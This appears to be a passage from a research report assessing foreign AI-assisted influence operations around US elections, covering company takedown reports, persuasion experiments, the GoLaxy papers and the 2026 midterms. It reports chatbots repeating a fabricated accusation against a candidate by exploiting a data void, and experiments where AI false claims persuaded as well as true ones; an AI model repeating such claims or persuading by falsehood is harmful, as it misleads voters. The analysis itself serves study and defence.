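Technology companies have evidence that journalists can't get. Social networks, for example, can see which accounts work together and whether real users respond to them. In late 2023, according to CyberScoop, Meta said that real users on its platforms had done little to spread Doppelganger's fake news outlets, although it considered Doppelganger the largest Russian covert operation since 2017. In September of that year, however, Microsoft had found that AI-generated images from Chinese propagandists drew more engagement from real users. This fits Brandt's suggestion that AI might help China more than Russia, but engagement doesn't show that the images changed anyone's opinion.

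An AI company can see what operators type into its model. The Ash Center reports that before the 2024 vote, OpenAI disrupted an Iranian operation that aimed to divide Americans. The company's later reports regularly describe similar cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases of scams, hacking and covert influence. Some probably involved Chinese operators, and others may have had links to Russia or Iran.

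The operators wanted help with a lot of office work. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the same person had also asked it to edit status reports about a much wider set of covert operations. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that the company had banned. The full *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to support an influencer's criticism of the United States, and who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several social networks. Brandt had predicted that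 China would invent internet users. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on Russian accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community based in Israel.

A company chooses which cases to publish, and it has an interest in showing that it catches abusers. It also sees only part of each operation. Operators may use several companies' models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges, so a campaign can continue after one model refuses a request. The Moscow group that the US Treasury sanctioned at the end of 2024 had its own AI server, and its use of that server would not have appeared in any such company's records. These reports are good evidence that foreign governments' operatives use AI routinely, but they can't be used to work out what share of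 all operations use it.

### Was the fear overstated?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that it was. In a shorter version, *Generative AI and elections*, they question the idea that AI will flood elections with falsehoods. For such a flood to matter, AI must help liars more than honest publishers, the material must reach people and hold their attention, and it must then persuade them. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument and think most AI content fails at the second, because voters are already overwhelmed with messages and each new one has to compete with the rest.

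Simon and Altay also doubt the third step. They cite a review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Candidates, parties and other groups spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 cycle. If professionals with that budget change few minds, a foreign operator with cheaply produced articles is unlikely to do better. Simon and Altay also doubt that realism would help much, since people judge a video largely by who shares it. They expect a poor-quality clip shared by the BBC to have far more impact than a high-quality one from an ordinary user.

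The best reply comes from Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson, who also worked on the DC Weekly study. They accept that persuasion is hard but deny that it is the main goal. They told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that Russia often tries to change what people talk about. They tracked 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance, spread by a Russian operation known as Storm-1516. Each story contained a word that almost nobody had used about him before, such as "Cartier" in a tale about his wife's shopping, so the researchers could count how many posts about Zelenskyy on X used that word before and after the story appeared. On average, a story made up about 8 percent of the conversation about him in the week after its release.

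That is a large share for a lie, even though the count includes posts that mocked or corrected the story. It counters Simon and Altay's argument about reach, but it is much weaker evidence that AI was responsible, because Storm-1516 spread these stories through influencers and the researchers did not compare stories made with and without AI. The reply supports Brandt's general concern about influence operations better than her specific concern about AI.

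Linvill thinks the danger is that policymakers will mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. Brandt had made a similar argument about fake letters to Congress. None of the operations described here involved such letters, but a list of public deepfakes would not include them, since only the offices that receive them can count them. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) mentions research on whether elected officials reply to AI-written messages. Such experiments can show that the tactic might work, but not that a foreign government has tried it.

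### The 2026 midterms

By the midterms of 3 November 2026, Russian operators were using deepfakes far more openly than in 2024. From early September, a bot network called Matryoshka posted videos on X in which fake versions of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. Some showed as many as 200,000 views in the first hour, but then the count stopped rising, and they got almost no likes or reposts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that fake engagement had inflated the numbers.

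Storm-1516 did better. On 20 October, a new account on X posted two videos that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), fifteen bots shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings picked up one of the videos. It had about 857,000 views within a day. Linvill said that the group typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces, which combines the staged videos of 2024 with the deepfakes Brandt had warned about. Another fake, aimed at Sherrod Brown in Ohio, used photographs of his former staff in a mock newscast. Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes, called it "fairly low-tech", according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

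Within about two days, X suspended the account that first posted the Talarico videos. By then, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot had repeated the accusation to users who asked about it on the morning after it appeared. The day before the vote, Brandt, now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote about this in the Council's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. She argued that AI had become a way to distribute propaganda as well as to make it, since a chatbot presents a false claim as an authoritative answer. In 2023 she had worried that propagandists would use LLMs to fill search results, but had said little about people asking LLMs questions directly.

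Norden told Hendrix that in the Brennan Center's tests, every chatbot disputed every older election conspiracy theory the researchers tried, even under repeated pressure. The Talarico story was new, so there was no authoritative rebuttal for the chatbots to find. Researchers call such a gap a data void, and Simon and Altay had named it as one place where AI content might have more effect. Brandt thought Storm-1516 might have benefited from the gap by accident, but other operators can now exploit such gaps on purpose.

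Javaid (2026) noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico won. So the fake did not decide the race, though it may still have lost him votes. According to Meduza, the intelligence agencies had also found no proven Russian attempts to hack election systems or campaign networks in their classified report to Congress. So there was still no public sign of the AI-assisted phishing that Brandt had feared.

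American campaigns used AI on a much larger scale than any known foreign operation did. By early October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, had counted $80 million spent on AI-generated advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project later counted 220 advertisements and more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Many of these advertisements did not disclose that AI had made them. One showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

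## Evidence on personalised persuasion and on doubt about real material

Researchers have to question people to find out whether a message changes minds, preferably after randomly choosing who sees it. Since 2023 they have done this with tens of thousands of participants, so persuasion is one of the better-tested parts of Brandt's forecast. There is much less evidence on doubt about genuine material.

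### AI articles against real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, the early benchmark, tested GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six English-language articles from covert campaigns that probably served Russia or Iran. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating each article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write its own versions. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, one of which was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border.

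About 24 percent of people who had read nothing on a subject agreed with the propaganda's claim about it, compared with 47 percent of those who had read the original propaganda and about 44 percent of those who had read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions and picked the best results, the AI articles were at least as persuasive as the originals.

The experiment shows that AI could replace a human writer, and the DC Weekly survey later found the same with a real site. The jump of about 20 points is weaker evidence about elections, because a voter's choice of president is much harder to change than an opinion on who was paying for the wall. Few respondents can have had firm views on that question, and the researchers asked them right after they had read about it.

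### How much personalisation adds

Brandt feared messages tailored to the individual. The largest test of that idea is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. In the average condition, their final ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of a control group that had no persuasive chat.

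The researchers tried personalisation in three ways. They told the model what the person thought at the outset and why. They trained models on conversations that came with details such as participants' age, gender and party. And they used a second model, which had the same details, to choose the reply most likely to work on that person. Together these methods added 0.43 points, and none added more than one point in any of the experiments. Other changes did much more:

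| Change to the AI | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Switching from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to one from March 2025 | 3.50 |

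Picking the best reply is the closest of these methods to the A/B testing Brandt described. The researchers trained the second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change opinions, and it then chose among at least a dozen candidates at each turn. Brandt had treated testing and personalisation as one danger, but here choosing replies this way increased persuasion about five times as much as personalisation did. It added less, 0.63 points on average, to commercial models that their developers had already refined. It raised the effect of one small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. An operator with its own server, like the sanctioned Moscow group, could run such a model.

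However, it would have trouble getting the training data. Each of those 56,283 conversations came with a measure of the person's opinion before and after, whereas a propagandist on X sees only likes and reposts.

Other experiments on personalisation have had mixed results, according to a research review in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). It cites a 2024 experiment in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile did significantly better than generic ones. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the humans in 64 percent of the cases where the two differed. Because that figure compares an AI with humans, it reflects both the value of the details and the model's general skill at arguing.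 Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared customised and generic messages more directly in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). Among Americans, they found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The best estimate is therefore that personalisation makes messages slightly more persuasive. The models were given only a handful of facts about each person, so the effect could be larger with more data. Nobody has published a comparable test using years of someone's posts and contacts, the kind of material a state might collect.

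### From a paid chat to an election

Packing the conversation with claims that a reader could in principle check worked best in the 2025 experiments. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points.

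The likely reason was speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. This is worrying because a propagandist with a fast model could lie with little or no loss of persuasiveness.

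In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for candidates, rather than their views on policy, in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. Americans were evidently harder to persuade about a choice they had heard about for months. Nature Asia (2025) noted that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effect would carry over to a real campaign.

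A foreign operation would face several obstacles that the researchers did not. The researchers paid people to take part, and conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. An operator has to find voters, get past the platforms' checks on accounts, and hold the voters' attention. In a real campaign, the other side also responds. Most known operations publish articles, posts and videos instead of holding conversations, and in the 2025 experiments a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

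In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The average change in opinion across an electorate is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on each, so reach matters as much as skill. If a foreign operation got one voter in a thousand to complete such a chat, average opinion would shift by 0.013 points at first and by 0.002 points months later. These points measure agreement with a policy, not votes. An operation aimed at a few thousand people in one close race would have a better chance of affecting the result, if it could identify them and keep them talking.

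This obstacle may be shrinking. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. The experiments suggest that Brandt was right to single out robocalls that converse with voters. There is less support for her expectation that messages would be persuasive because they were tailored to the person.

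### GoLaxy

The best-known evidence that China is trying to build such tools comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of what seemed to be the company's internal papers, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. (He is not the Josh Goldstein of the propaganda experiment.) Brett Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson described the papers that August in an essay that also ran in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). Vanderbilt later published the archive as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

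The papers describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. It collects posts from Chinese and Western social networks, tracks public opinion and the arguments of influential people, and builds profiles of individuals. Generative AI then writes content to suit a person's values and weak points, and fake accounts post it, comment and reply. This is close to what Brandt had imagined in 2023 that China might do.

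The company claimed to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, more than 2,000 other American public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. All the members of Congress named in the papers were Republicans. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the papers do not show how detailed these profiles were or what the company did with them. A profile could be as basic as a record of a politician's position on Taiwan, which any embassy keeps.

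GoLaxy denied building a bot network or a psychological profiling tool, doing any work on Hong Kong or elections, and collecting data specifically on American officials. It also denied any tie to the government, but when The New York Times asked for comment, the company began removing references to its national security work for the government from its website. Axios could not independently verify the papers (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025), but former American officials told the Times that US spy agencies had information confirming the company's work with Chinese intelligence.

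Even if the papers are genuine, they are partly a sales pitch. A contractor that wants government money has good reason to claim that its system "has already produced certain political effects", and the papers contain no example of the conversations its fake people supposedly hold. Most of the dated papers are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Hong Kong campaign they describe used 180,000 Twitter accounts to blunt opposition to the 2020 national security law. It took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot show what newer language models add.

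Taiwan is a more recent case. In December 2023, a month before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. It is not clear whether GoLaxy wrote or spread any of them, and the party Beijing opposed kept the presidency. If the papers are right, the company had collected 170 detailed files on politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. Taipei Times (2026) reported these figures from an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group.

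For the United States, the record shows only preparation. Former officials said they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations there. To influence American voters, the company would have to turn its database of profiles into messages, get real people to read them, and change what those people thought. The papers document none of these steps for an American audience. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, told The New York Times that such operations are "harder than they sound".

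GoLaxy is more useful as evidence of how China organises this work. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) used company websites and procurement records to show that GoLaxy belongs to a large commercial industry, which developed by monitoring and steering opinion inside China. Some of these firms now work on Western social media too. Beijing therefore has a choice of suppliers, and exposing one will not remove the capability.

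### Crying "fake"

On 7 August 2024, Kamala Harris spoke to thousands of people at an airport near Detroit. Four days later, Donald Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that nobody had been there and that she had "A.I.'d" the picture. Reporters had attended the rally and many people had filmed it from different angles, so news organisations refuted his claim within hours.

The party in Argentina may have used the liar's dividend to escape blame for its recordings, while Trump used it to deny a rival's success. Trump's denial supports Brandt's point that genuine material becomes easier to deny. It is not evidence of foreign influence, and it does not show how many people believed him.

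In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether the tactic works. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they presented real scandals involving politicians and varied the politician's response. Some responses stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while others attacked the story as a smear by opponents, to rally supporters. Both kinds raised support for the politician, among opponents as well as allies, and worked better than an apology or silence.

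Claims that a scandal was fake worked against written reports but were largely ineffective when participants saw the scandal on video. The claims did not lower general trust in the media. The video result counts somewhat against Brandt's warning, which was mainly about genuine recordings and images. However, the researchers ran the experiments before anyone with a phone could generate a realistic video, and people may have come to trust footage less since then. The result may therefore no longer hold, and the experiments would be well worth repeating.

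The long-running surveys are a poor substitute because their questions are about the news in general. Gallup asks Americans each year whether they trust the mass media to report fully, accurately and fairly. The share with at least a fair amount of trust fell from around 70 percent in the 1970s to 32 percent in both 2016 and 2023, then to 31 percent in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025. Most of the fall came before generative AI, and the latest drop could have many causes. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, which covers dozens of countries, found that worry about telling real from fake news online rose only slightly as the tools spread, from 56 percent of people in 2023 to 59 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2025.

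Neither survey measures exactly what Brandt predicted. To test her forecast, researchers would have to show similar sets of real and fake pictures to comparable groups year after year. Only an increase in the share of real pictures that people reject would confirm it. Suppose people accept 80 percent of the real pictures and 40 percent of the fakes in the first year, then 70 percent and 30 percent in the second. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well people tell real from fake, is still 40 points, but people now reject 30 percent of the real pictures instead of 20 percent.

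Even then, it would be hard to say who was responsible. People may grow suspicious because they have been fooled by a fake, because politicians they like keep calling things fake, or because they already distrust journalists. Warnings can also make people suspicious. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues found that common remedies such as fact-checks made people less likely to believe both false and true statements. Every voter hears about AI, so there is no unexposed group to compare with. A Russian operation might add to the general suspicion, but a survey could not separate its effect from Trump's, or from that of the experts who warned about deepfakes.

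### Brandt's view after leaving government

Brandt returned to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in November 2025 for an episode titled *Are We Ready?*, again with James Lindsay. She said deepfakes dominate the public mind and are a real threat, but she was "at least as worried" about China getting better at influence operations. Beijing had been ham-handed, she said, but mass testing of messages could change that.

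Brandt had made the same argument in 2023, but now she had an example. She cited GoLaxy, a firm that profiled Americans and used AI to make content that was "potentially more personalized, more persuasive". The word "potentially" is needed because the experiments give her good grounds to worry about testing but rather weak ones to worry about personalisation. GoLaxy's papers show that it intended to do both.

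Her emphasis on companies that sell influence was newer. She listed three trends: more countries and groups running operations, the rise of commercial firms that work for them, and technology that helps those firms. A government that hires a contractor hides its role, which makes attribution harder. Her office had already warned about hired marketing firms in July 2024, so this emphasis probably comes more from her time in government than from any advance in AI.

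The same experience seems to explain her clearest change of priority. She said policymakers had constantly wanted to know whether a given item was real or synthetic, but she thought it mattered more whether a foreign government was behind it, and for what purpose. Intelligence agencies have a legal reason to agree, because a message's foreign origin separates a national security matter from the protected speech of Americans. The staged hit-and-run video also supports her view, since viewers could not have learned who made it by testing it for AI.

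Attribution does little about the danger Brandt called the most important one in 2023. When Trump said the Detroit crowd did not exist, everyone knew who was speaking, but voters needed proof that the picture was genuine. An agency that looks only for foreign involvement has no role in such a case, and probably should not have one. Brandt still said in 2025 that democracies depend on the idea that the truth can be known, but she said it to argue that the United States should not run deceptive operations of its own. She no longer presented the loss of that idea as the main threat from AI.

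She also looked beyond elections, which she called a flash point for foreign influence but not "the start and end point". Universities and private companies were also targets, and when she left, the government was still working out how to respond in those cases. In a later example, Chinese operators posted comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, in an attempt to sway an American debate about technology policy. Their accounts were one of the two groups that OpenAI banned in June 2026. Her November 2026 article on chatbots added a danger she had not raised in either interview.
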